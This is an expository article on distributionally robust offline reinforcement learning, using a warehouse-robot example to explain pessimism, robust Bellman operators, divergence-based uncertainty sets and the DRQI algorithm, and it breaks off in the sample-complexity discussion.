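# Distributionally robust learning for offline reinforcement learning under model mismatch

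## What goes wrong when a policy is learned from old data and used somewhere else?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program makes a sequence of decisions, receives rewards, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. Its best-known successes, such as superhuman play at Go, came from enormous amounts of trial and error. In medicine, driving or online advertising, trial and error is slow, expensive or dangerous, but records of past decisions often exist. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset of such records to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, without further interaction with the environment.

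A policy learned from old data can perform poorly because the data are too few or too one-sided to estimate what each action leads to, or because the environment where the policy is used behaves differently from the one that produced the data. One way to address both problems is distributionally robust learning, which aims to choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across a set of plausible models.

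### The decision problem

The usual setting is the discounted Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for taking action $a$ in state $s$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for the next state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

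A warehouse robot, for example, has two states, upright and fallen. While upright, it can move fast for a reward of 1 per step or slowly for a reward of 0.6. A fast step ends in a fall with probability 0.05, and a slow step never does. A fallen robot stays down and earns nothing more. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of future steps that matter, is 10.

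The value of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is the discounted reward it earns on average from there:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; s_0 = s \,\big]$$

where $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ are the state, action and reward at step $t$.

For the upright robot, always moving fast has value $1/(1-0.9\times 0.95) \approx 6.90$ and always moving slowly has value $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$, so fast is the better policy. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Taking one slow step and then always moving fast has value $0.6 + 0.9\times 6.90 \approx 6.81$. A single slow step therefore lowers the value by 0.09, while always moving slowly lowers it by 0.90.

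If the transition probabilities are known, value iteration finds the best policy by repeating the ordinary Bellman update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow \max_a Q(s,a)$$

Starting from zero, the value of the upright state goes to 1, then 1.86, then 2.59, and settles at 6.90. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$.

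The occupancy distribution $d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a)$ is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. For the always-fast policy, this share is about 0.69 for "upright, fast" and 0.31 for the fallen state. The suboptimality gap is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one, averaged over the starting states. A method's sample complexity is the number of data points sufficient to bring this gap below a chosen $\varepsilon$ with high probability.

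### Three ways to end up with the wrong pace

The learner has only a log of $N$ transitions, not the fall probability of 0.05. Each transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The behaviour distribution $\mu$ describes how often each state-action pair appears in the log, and the nominal model $P_0$ is the set of transition probabilities that generated the next states.

Suppose first that the log contains 20 fast steps. The obvious estimate of the fall probability is the fraction of those steps that ended in a fall, and fast looks better than slow as long as that fraction stays below about 7.4%. In roughly 26% of such logs the robot falls at least twice, so the estimate is 10% or more and value iteration on the estimated model picks the slow pace, at a loss of 0.90. This mistake comes from sampling error alone, and it practically never happens with 2,000 fast steps.

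Suppose instead that a cautious operator always drove slowly. A million more records from the same operator would still contain no fast steps, so the log would look the same whether fast steps ended in a fall 5% or 50% of the time. This partial coverage is harmful because the missing state-action pairs are the ones the best policy needs.

Suppose the learner has an unlimited log of both paces, recorded on a dry floor, but the robot is deployed in a warehouse with a polished floor, where a fast step ends in a fall with probability 0.10. The fast pace is worth 5.26 there, and the slow pace is still worth 6. The learned policy uses the fast pace, which is optimal for the nominal model, but model mismatch makes it worth 0.74 less than the slow pace in the deployment environment.

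Few samples and missing actions both make it hard to estimate the nominal model $P_0$, and better data from the old warehouse would fix either problem. But even perfect knowledge of $P_0$ would not reduce the loss caused by changed dynamics. Wang, Sun and Zou base their method on much the same distinction between limited data and mismatch in *A Unified Principle of Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*.

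The term "distribution shift" has two meanings. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022), it means the difference between what the data-collecting policy visited and what a good policy would visit in the same, unchanged environment. In supervised learning, it usually means that the test data come from a different source than the training data. A method that addresses the first kind of shift may not address the second, so the claim that an algorithm "handles distribution shift" is of little use unless readers know which kind is meant.

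Much of the theory of offline reinforcement learning assumes that the dynamics do not change. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) require only that the data come from the same decision process in which the policy will be judged. They call this condition minimal, and it was by the standards of the literature, but it does not hold for the robot on the polished floor.

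### How much the data must cover

Within a single environment, the standard measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient. For a policy $\pi$ it is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data do:

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Older analyses required this ratio to be bounded for every policy at once, a condition called uniform concentrability. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) requires only single-policy concentrability, which bounds the ratio for one reference policy, normally the best one.

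The single-policy condition is much weaker than the uniform one, as a one-step choice between two actions shows. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, so its expected reward is 0.25. Suppose 99% of the data shows A and 1% shows B. The best policy always takes A, and its coefficient is $1/0.99$, or about 1.01. The uniform coefficient must also account for the policy that always takes B, so it is $1/0.01 = 100$. If B never appears in the data, the uniform coefficient is infinite and the single-policy one is 1. Hospitals and haulage firms tend to have data on competent behaviour, which can easily satisfy the single-policy condition but fail the uniform one.

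This weaker condition can still fail. With the cautious operator's log, the coefficient of the always-fast policy is infinite, so a theorem stated relative to that policy gives no guarantee. Li and colleagues relax the requirement a little further by capping the numerator at $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of states, so that the pairs a good policy visits constantly can make up a smaller share of the dataset. When the dynamics may change, the requirement becomes stricter, because the reference policy may visit different states under each model in the set.

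### Pessimism

Good coverage of the best action does not by itself protect a naive learner. Take 100 records of the two-action problem, 99 of A and one of B. With probability 1/4 the single record of B shows a reward of 1, B's average beats A's 0.5, and a learner that picks the highest average picks the worse action. Nor does a larger dataset cure this in general. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size from 500 upwards there is a problem of this type in which the best action has more than nine tenths of the probability under $\mu$ and the highest-average rule still loses almost 0.3 in expectation. (The problem may depend on the dataset size.)

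A course of action that the data cover poorly can look good in the data by chance. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, and they distinguish it from intrinsic uncertainty, which is the loss that arises because the data do not cover what the best policy would do.

The cure for spurious correlation is pessimism, which means valuing poorly observed actions below their estimate. The common way to do it is a lower-confidence-bound (LCB) penalty, subtracted inside the Bellman update:

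$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a)\,V(s') - b(s,a)$$

Hats mark estimates from the data, and $b(s,a)$ is a bound on the estimation error. The bound shrinks as the pair $(s,a)$ appears more often, and in the simplest versions it is proportional to one over the square root of the count. The one-step problem has no future rewards, so an action's score is its average reward minus $b$. The penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use for such problems subtracts about 0.17 from A's average, leaving a score of 0.33. B appears only once, so its penalty is 1.73 and its score is at most −0.73. The learner therefore chooses A, however high B's one recorded reward was.

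When the data resemble good behaviour, this caution doesn't ruin the policy, mostly because the rarely seen actions it penalizes are mainly ones that a good policy avoids anyway. The bound on the learned policy's loss then depends on how well the data cover the good policy, not on how well they cover the rest of the state-action space. Where the data miss the good policy, a pessimistic method still performs comparably to the best policy they do cover. On the cautious operator's log, it picks the slow pace and collects 6. The remaining loss of 0.90 comes from intrinsic uncertainty, and Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can eliminate this kind of loss for the class of problems they study.

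Early guarantees overstated how quickly the data requirement grows with the horizon. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved a guarantee that requires on the order of $SC^\star/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ data points, where $C^\star$ is the coefficient of the best policy. Li and colleagues reduced this to $SC^\star/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, which is a hundred times fewer at an effective horizon of 10. Their method reuses all the data in every pass, and its penalty accounts for how much the next-state value varies. They also proved a matching lower bound, so this worst-case rate cannot be improved except by logarithmic factors. The number of data points can be far smaller than $S^2A$, which is roughly the number of transition probabilities to estimate when there are $A$ actions, so a learner can find a near-optimal policy even when the data leave most of the model badly estimated.

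Pessimism is not always the best use of the data. In one-step problems where the best action makes up more than half the records, copying the most frequent action has an error that falls exponentially with the size of the dataset. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no single setting of the LCB penalty matches this and also performs optimally on more mixed data. A more important limitation for a robot on a new floor is that the penalty $b$ goes to zero as the data grow. Given enough records from the dry warehouse, the penalised learner recommends the fast pace as if there were no penalty.

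### Learning for the worst case

Protection that does not fade with more data has to come from a different objective. Supervised learning, where a model predicts an outcome and incurs a loss for each error, gives the simplest example. Suppose one predictor has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of cases and 0.6 on the other 10%, which are harder, while a second has a loss of 0.2 on every case. Ordinary training minimises average loss on the training data, so it selects the first predictor, which averages 0.15 against 0.20. If the hard cases grow to 30% of the total after deployment, the first predictor's average loss rises to 0.25 while the second's stays at 0.20. The second predictor has the lower average loss whenever hard cases exceed 20% of the total.

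Minimax learning builds that possibility into the objective. In place of the loss under the data distribution $P_0$, it minimises the largest average loss under any distribution $P$ within a distance $\sigma$ of it:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P:\, D(P,P_0)\le\sigma} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta;X)]$$

Here $\theta$ is the predictor, $\ell$ is its loss on a case $X$, and $D$ is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the set is large enough to include a distribution with a 30% hard group, the second predictor does best on this objective.

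Distributionally robust optimisation is much older than its use in machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They place it between two older traditions. Stochastic programming optimises an average under a probability distribution assumed to be known, and its answers can be sensitive to errors in that distribution. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and guards against the worst parameter value in a set, which can make it too conservative. Early distributionally robust work followed Scarf in considering all distributions with a few fixed moments. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so these sets always contain implausible members. From about 2013, according to Kuhn and colleagues, researchers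 turned to sets of all distributions within a tunable radius of a reference distribution, usually the empirical one.

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the same formula serves two purposes. The radius should shrink as the data grow if the aim is good performance under the original distribution despite limited data, but it should stay fixed if the aim is protection against a changed distribution. In offline reinforcement learning, the shrinking radius becomes the data radius $\kappa$ and the fixed one becomes the mismatch radius $\sigma$.

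Duchi and Namkoong study the fixed kind and show that guarding against nearby distributions amounts to controlling the losses on the hardest part of the original distribution. This does not require labeling the hard group in advance. The hard tenth of the original cases makes up 30% of the worst third, so the first predictor's average loss on that third is 0.25, the same as its loss after the shift.

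In one simulation, they trained linear classifiers on 100 points and then rotated the true decision boundary in the test data. With no rotation, ordinary training had the lowest average loss. Under large rotations the order reversed, and the most robust of the models they compared had the lowest loss. Robustness can also make the error fall more slowly as the sample grows, depending on which set of distributions the model guards against. For chi-square sets, which limit the average squared change in the likelihood of each case, the error of the robust estimate falls in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as in ordinary learning. For more permissive sets it falls more slowly, and Duchi and Namkoong prove that no estimator can avoid this.

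Carrying the objective over to decisions means replacing the loss by the policy's value, so that the minimum and the maximum change places, and replacing the set of data distributions by an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition models:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \; V_P^\pi(\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy, and a robust Bellman operator can compute it when the set has a suitable structure. Let $\mathcal{P}$ contain every model in which a fast step ends in a fall with a probability between 0 and 0.10 while slow steps stay safe. The robust value of the fast pace is 5.26 and that of the slow pace is 6, so the robust policy is slow. It gains 0.74 if the floor turns out to be polished and gives up 0.90 if nothing has changed. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely polished floors are, and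 the objective takes no account of that.

The choice of pace also depends on the shape of the set. If slow steps can also end in a fall, with a probability of up to 0.05, the robust value of the slow pace drops to 4.14. The fast pace is then the better choice again, even though the learner is guarding against more possibilities.

Offline learning adds a further difficulty because the uncertainty set must be centred on $P_0$, which the learner can only estimate. Wang and colleagues note that a set of radius $\sigma$ around the estimate covers the changed dynamics but generally still gives a suboptimal policy, since it doesn't account for error in the estimate. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2024) addresses both problems, using the worst case over the set to handle changed dynamics and subtracting a data-driven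 penalty to account for sampling error from limited data.

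## How does a worst-case objective become an algorithm that can be run?

Finding the policy with the highest robust value means solving one optimisation problem inside another. A problem with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion deterministic policies, and the robust value of each is a minimum over infinitely many models. Ordinary value iteration finds the best policy for a single model without listing the policies. For some uncertainty sets, a small change to its update lets it compute the minimum too, but for others there is almost certainly no fast method.

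A robust Markov decision process has the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor as an ordinary one, but replaces the single transition model with a set of models $\mathcal{P}$. The objective is to find the policy that maximizes the minimum expected discounted return over the models in $\mathcal{P}$. The standard references are *Robust Dynamic Programming* (Iyengar, 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005).

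Iyengar's report *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), which preceded the article, describes the worst-case objective as a game. The decision maker commits to a policy, and an adversary who has seen it picks the model under which the policy earns the least reward. The adversary is a way to picture the minimum over models and need not exist.

### Why the general problem is hard

Suppose a robot has to cross two aisles, and a cleaning crew polishes exactly one of them each night. The robot falls with probability 0.10 in the polished aisle and never in the other. Whichever aisle the crew polishes, the robot crosses both aisles with probability 0.9.

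Value iteration works backwards, one state at a time. It would multiply the worst case for the last aisle, 0.9, by the worst case for the aisle before it, also 0.9, and get $0.9\times 0.9 = 0.81$. No model in the set has this value, because both aisles would have to be polished. With twenty aisles and one polished floor, the true worst case is still 0.9, but the backward calculation gives 0.12.

To get the right answer, an algorithm must track what a bad transition in one state implies about all the other states. That is easy with a list of two models, but Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that for general sets it is NP-hard even to compute the robust value of one fixed policy. This means no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State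 Spaces*, point out that the result holds for finite state spaces and for sets described by finitely many linear inequalities.

Finding the best policy can be hard even when the uncertainty set is small. In *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Li (2025) constructs finite-horizon problems with only two candidate models in which this task is NP-hard if the policy must pick one definite action from the current state. The difficulty lies entirely in choosing the policy, since evaluating one only requires computing its value under each model and keeping the lower value. Allowing randomised policies doesn't remove the difficulty, because Li also gives instances where the robust value has suboptimal local optima, and a method that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck at one.

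### One state-action pair at a time

Rectangularity rules out this kind of link between states. In its state-action form, each pair $(s,a)$ has its own set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of next-state distributions, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains every combination of them:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$$

In the example, a rectangular set that allows polish in either aisle must also contain the model with polish in both. The backward calculation is then exact, and 0.81 is the robust value. If the real set is not rectangular, value iteration solves the problem for a larger rectangular set around it. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) warns that this gives only a bound on the true robust value, and that the resulting policy is too conservative and may do poorly on new data.

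A more sophisticated recursion would not avoid this drawback. Li, Hu and colleagues note that whenever the recursion gives the correct robust value for every policy, the problem is equivalent to one with a rectangular set. That set may be rectangular only in the looser state-wise sense, which allows links between the actions available in one state.

Rectangularity as Iyengar defines it also lets the adversary choose a new distribution each time the robot returns to the same state and action, although a real floor doesn't change from one step to the next. Iyengar proves that if a policy depends only on the current state, its worst case is the same whether the adversary may change its choice or must keep one distribution per state-action pair. The policy behaves the same way on every return, so a choice that was worst the first time is worst again. A decision maker with a memory could do better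 on a fixed floor by learning from the first few slips how slippery it is, but the robust formulation doesn't account for that possible gain.

### The robust Bellman operator

Take a deterministic policy $\pi$ and let $a=\pi(s)$. Its robust value from state $s$ splits into the first reward and everything after it. Let $p$ be the next-state distribution for the first step and $P'$ the model for all later steps. Then

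$$V^\pi_{\mathcal{P}}(s) = \min_{p,\,P'}\Big\{ r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V^\pi_{P'}(s')\Big\} = r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V^\pi_{\mathcal{P}}(s')$$

The second equality moves the minimum over $P'$ inside the sum. This is valid because the choice of $p$ does not restrict $P'$, and because one model can be the worst from every next state at once. The step fails if exactly one aisle must be polished, since polish in the first aisle then rules out polish in the second.

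Choosing the best action at every step gives the robust Bellman operator:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\max_b Q(s',b)$$

If each set holds a single distribution, this is the ordinary Bellman update.

Repeating the update converges because $\mathcal{T}$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two Q-functions closer together. Suppose $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ differ by at most $\Delta$ anywhere. Their state values $V_1$ and $V_2$ (the maxima over actions) then also differ by at most $\Delta$. Let $p_2$ be the worst distribution for $V_2$. It may not be the worst one for $V_1$, so

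$$\min_p \mathbb{E}_p[V_1] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{p_2}[V_1] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{p_2}[V_2]+\Delta \;=\; \min_p\mathbb{E}_p[V_2]+\Delta$$

The same argument with the roles swapped shows that the two minima differ by at most $\Delta$, so after multiplying by $\gamma$, the updated values differ by at most $\gamma\Delta$. Therefore $\mathcal{T}$ has exactly one fixed point, the optimal robust Q-function, and each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the error starts at 10 or less and is below 0.01 after 66 passes, the same guarantee as for ordinary value iteration.

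Robust value iteration applies the operator until the values settle:

1. Set $Q(s,a)=0$ for every state-action pair.
2. For every state, set $V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$.
3. For every pair, find the lowest expectation of $V$ over the next-state distributions in $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$.
4. Set $Q(s,a)$ to the reward plus $\gamma$ times that lowest expectation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $V$ changes by less than $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/(4\gamma)$ in every state, then pick the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

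Iyengar shows that, with this stopping rule, the computed values are within $\varepsilon/4$ of the robust optimum and the resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of it.

For the warehouse robot, with a fall probability of up to 0.10 on fast steps, step 3 selects 0.10 once the upright state has a positive value. The value of that state rises to 1, then 1.81, then 2.47. The fast pace has the higher $Q$ for the first nine passes, because early passes count only a few future steps and a fall therefore loses little future reward. On the tenth pass the slow pace has the higher $Q$, 4.626 against 4.623, and the value then climbs towards 6.

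None of this depends on the shape of the sets. Iyengar's proofs cover even a plain list of candidate distributions for each pair. But the shape determines how much work step 3 takes.

### Four ways to measure distance

Most sets contain every next-state distribution $p$ within distance $\sigma$ of the nominal one, $p_0$. Step 3 then has as many unknowns as there are next states, but for the usual distances, Lagrangian duality reduces it to a search over one number, the penalty per unit of distance that replaces the limit on distance.

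Let the next states have values $v$ of 10, 5 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The nominal expectation is 8.

**Total variation.** This distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, $\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|p(s')-p_0(s')|$, or the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The worst distribution takes $\sigma$ from the best next states and gives it to the worst one. At a radius of 0.1 it moves 0.1 from the value-10 state to the value-0 state, so the probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the expectation falls to 7. In dual form,

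$$\min_p \mathbb{E}_p[v] = \max_{\alpha}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\min(v,\alpha)]-\sigma\big(\alpha-\min_{s'}v(s')\big)\Big\}$$

where $\alpha$ lies between the lowest and highest next-state values. The maximum always falls on one of the values in $v$, here $\alpha=10$, which gives $8-0.1\times10=7$. Sorting the $S$ next states takes on the order of $S\log S$ operations, against $S$ for an ordinary expectation. If rewards don't depend on the next state, one sort per pass serves every state-action pair.

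**Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.** This is the average log-ratio $\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\big(p(s')/p_0(s')\big)$, and its dual is

$$\min_p \mathbb{E}_p[v] = \max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{-v/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\sigma\Big\}$$

The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-v/\lambda}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. At a radius of 0.1, the best $\lambda$ is about 8.6, so each drop of 5 in value multiplies a state's relative weight by about 1.79. The probabilities become 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23, and the expectation is 6.39. No exact formula gives $\lambda$, but bisection finds it to any accuracy, using on the order of $S$ operations per step.

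The same radius can give different levels of caution under KL and total variation. A KL radius of about 0.04 lowers the expectation to 7, while total variation needs a radius of 0.1 to do the same. The KL worst case has probabilities of about 0.58, 0.24 and 0.18, so the middle state also becomes more likely.

**Chi-square divergence.** This is $\sum_{s'}\big(p(s')-p_0(s')\big)^2/p_0(s')$, the squared change in each probability relative to its nominal size. With $v_\alpha=\min(v,\alpha)$,

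$$\min_p \mathbb{E}_p[v] = \max_{\alpha}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[v_\alpha]-\sqrt{\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(v_\alpha)}\Big\}$$

The cap $\alpha$ matters only when the radius is so large that the formula would otherwise give some next state a negative probability, which doesn't happen in the example. The variance of the next-state values is 11, so a radius of 0.1 gives $8-\sqrt{0.1\times11}\approx6.95$. Iyengar solves this problem exactly, again in $S\log S$ operations. He also shows that a chi-square set always lies inside the KL set of the same radius, which is why its worst case of 6.95 is milder than the KL set's 6.39.

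**Wasserstein distance.** Here the cost of moving probability depends on how far it travels. Given a distance $d(s',s'')$ between next states, the Wasserstein distance is the cheapest total of probability times distance that turns $p_0$ into $p$. Its dual is

$$\min_p \mathbb{E}_p[v] = \max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\sum_{s'}p_0(s')\min_{s''}\big[v(s'')+\lambda\,d(s',s'')\big]-\lambda\sigma\Big\}$$

so each bit of probability goes wherever the next-state value plus the price of the journey is lowest. Suppose the three next states lie on a line in order of value, with neighbours one unit apart. Moving probability from 10 to 0 does twice the damage of moving it from 10 to 5 but costs twice as much, and at a radius of 0.1 the expectation falls to 7.5. Evaluating the dual at one $\lambda$ can take $S^2$ comparisons. In *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues,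 2023), every two distinct states are one unit apart, and the Wasserstein distance is then the same as total variation.

### What robustness costs in computing time

For KL sets, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found that the robust recursion has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion and concluded that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), however, wrote in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* that uncertainty about transitions makes these problems significantly more complex to solve and severely limits their scale. They designed faster algorithms for sets based on weighted sums of absolute changes, which include total variation sets.

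Iyengar's timings are closer to the second view. He solved random problems with ten actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and chi-square sets. With 500 states, ordinary and robust value iteration each needed a little over 150 passes, but the ordinary version took 4.7 seconds and the robust version 8.8. As the number of states increased from 200 to 2,000, the ratio of robust to ordinary running time rose from 0.7 to 4.8, while the logarithmic factor in the theory grows by less than 50%. Iyengar called the results preliminary and said the code still needed optimising, so they are weak evidence of what a good implementation would achieve.

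Value iteration only approximates the robust value. Linear programming, a standard exact method for ordinary decision processes, doesn't carry over easily because the constraints stop being convex. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, can find the robust value exactly, but for a long time no one had a good bound on its running time in the robust case. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. The bound covers total variation sets and sets that cap the change in each probability separately.

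The exact robust value is harder to compute when distance is measured by the Euclidean norm or a higher-order p-norm. For these uncertainty sets, Asadi and colleagues show that deciding whether the robust value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of roots does. In the Euclidean case these are square roots, and the complexity of comparing their sum with a whole number has been an open question since 1976. Value iteration can still approximate the robust value.

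### Next states that the data never show

The choice of distance matters more when the nominal distribution gives some next state zero probability. If the values are still 10, 5 and 0 but the nominal probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the expectation is 9. A total variation radius of 0.1 still allows 0.1 of probability to move from the value-10 state to the value-0 state, which lowers the expectation to 8.

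A KL or chi-square set cannot do this. Both divergences divide by each state's nominal probability, which is zero for the third state, so any distribution that gives that state positive probability is infinitely far away. At a radius of 0.1, the worst KL distribution has probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.

| Set, radius 0.1 | Lowest expectation, nominal 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Lowest expectation, nominal 0.8, 0.2, 0 | Can the unseen state get any probability? |
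|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 7.00 | 8.00 | yes |
| KL | 6.39 | 8.02 | no |
| Chi-square | 6.95 | 8.37 | no |
| Wasserstein, states on a line | 7.50 | 8.50 | yes |

The KL result of 8.02 is close to the total variation result only because the middle state is much worse than the best one. If the values were 10, 9.9 and 0, no KL set, however large, could lower the expectation below 9.9, while total variation at a radius of 0.1 would lower it from 9.98 to 8.98. The order of the two distributions in the KL formula also matters. With $p$ and $p_0$ swapped, the divergence stays finite, and the set can include distributions that give the unseen state some probability.

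This is a practical problem when the centre of the set is estimated from data. Iyengar proposed KL sets to cover sampling error, not changed dynamics, and took their radius from an approximate confidence region that shrinks as observations accumulate. With three possible next states and 30 observations of a state-action pair, his 95% region has a radius of about 0.10. But the approximation needs large samples. If the true fall probability is 0.05, the warehouse robot's log of 20 fast steps has about a 36% chance of containing no falls. The estimated fall probability is then zero, and the true distribution lies outside every KL set around that estimate, whatever the confidence level.

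Panaganti and colleagues avoid this by adding a constant to every next-state count before they compute the centre of a KL or chi-square set. Adding one to each count turns 0 falls in 20 steps into an estimated fall probability of 1/22, or about 4.5%. Total variation sets need no such correction, but they can give probability to physically impossible transitions, because a count of zero doesn't distinguish rare events from impossible ones. Asadi and colleagues restrict their sets to a list of possible next states for each pair, which solves the problem if the list is known.

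The minimisation can also amplify small errors in the nominal model. Shifting 0.01 of nominal probability from the value-10 state to the unseen state lowers the ordinary expectation by 0.10, from 9 to 8.9, but lowers the KL worst case at a radius of 0.1 by 0.21, from 8.02 to 7.81. Shi and Chi point out that the robust value is a highly nonlinear function of the nominal model with no closed-form expression, which makes the effect of sampling error much harder to control than in ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

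## Can a worst-case model make up for missing data?

Suppose the floor never changes, so the deployment environment is the nominal one, and the only problem is that the log has too few fast steps or none. A worst-case objective can still help, with an uncertainty set that holds the transition models consistent with the log. Panaganti and colleagues use this idea in their algorithm, Distributionally Robust Q-Iteration (DRQI). It addresses sampling error and partial coverage but gives no lasting protection against changed dynamics, because its uncertainty sets shrink to zero size as the data grow.

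### From counts to an uncertainty set

DRQI takes the rewards as known and treats only the transitions as uncertain. It works as follows:

1. Count how often each state-action pair appears, $N(s,a)$, and how often each next state follows it, $N(s,a,s')$.
2. Estimate the next-state distribution as $\hat P(s'|s,a)=N(s,a,s')/N(s,a)$. If the pair never appears, give every next state the probability $1/S$.
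3. Surround each estimate with a set of distributions whose size is the data radius $\kappa(s,a)$.
4. Starting from $Q=0$, repeat the update below until the values settle, then pick the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p:\,D(p,\hat P_{s,a})\le\kappa(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\max_b Q(s',b)$$

This is the robust Bellman operator with an estimated centre, so it converges like any other robust value iteration. The new part is the radius, which differs from pair to pair. For a pair with $n$ visits in a dataset of $N$ records, Panaganti and colleagues use these values:

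| Set | Centre | Data radius after $n$ visits | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | observed frequencies | $\sqrt{\max\{S,\,2\log(2SA/\delta)\}/n}$ | 1 |
| Wasserstein, all states one unit apart | observed frequencies | $\sqrt{c\,S\log(SA/\delta)/n}$ | 1 |
| KL | frequencies after adding 1 to each count | $c\,S\log(S^2A/\delta)\log N/n$ | $\log S$ |
| Chi-square | frequencies after adding about $\log(1/\delta)$ to each count | $c\,S\log(S^2A/\delta)/n$ | $S+1$ |

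Here $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the true model falls outside the set, and $c$ is a constant that may differ from row to row. The paper gives no value for $c$, so only the total variation set is ready to use as written. In every row, four times as many visits roughly halve the loss of value. This holds even though the KL and chi-square radii fall with $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, because both divergences behave like squared distances.

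With 16 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.05$, the term $2\log(2SA/\delta)$ is about 15.7. The number of states is slightly larger, so the total variation radius is $4/\sqrt n$. The radius is 1 at 16 visits, 0.4 at 100 and 0.1 at 1,600. With 16 or fewer visits, the set contains every possible next-state distribution, so the logged data for the state-action pair has no effect on its value.

As printed, the formula gives the wrong radius for pairs that never appear in the data. It multiplies the radius by an indicator that is zero when the count is zero, so the radius would be zero and the learner would treat the made-up uniform estimate from step 2 as exact instead of being cautious. The radius should be 1 for these pairs, because the proof in the appendix takes their set to contain every next-state distribution.

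The cautious operator's log has no fast steps, so the worst case for a fast step is a certain fall. The $Q$ of a fast step is therefore $1+0.9\times0=1$, while the $Q$ of a slow step approaches 6 as records of slow steps accumulate. Both DRQI and the LCB penalty lead to the slow pace.

### Why covering the best policy is enough

Panaganti and colleagues prove that DRQI comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ once the dataset has on the order of

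$$\frac{C^\star S^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

records, up to logarithmic factors, where $C^\star$ is the concentrability coefficient of $\pi^\star$. The order is the same for all four sets. The argument below follows the total variation case.

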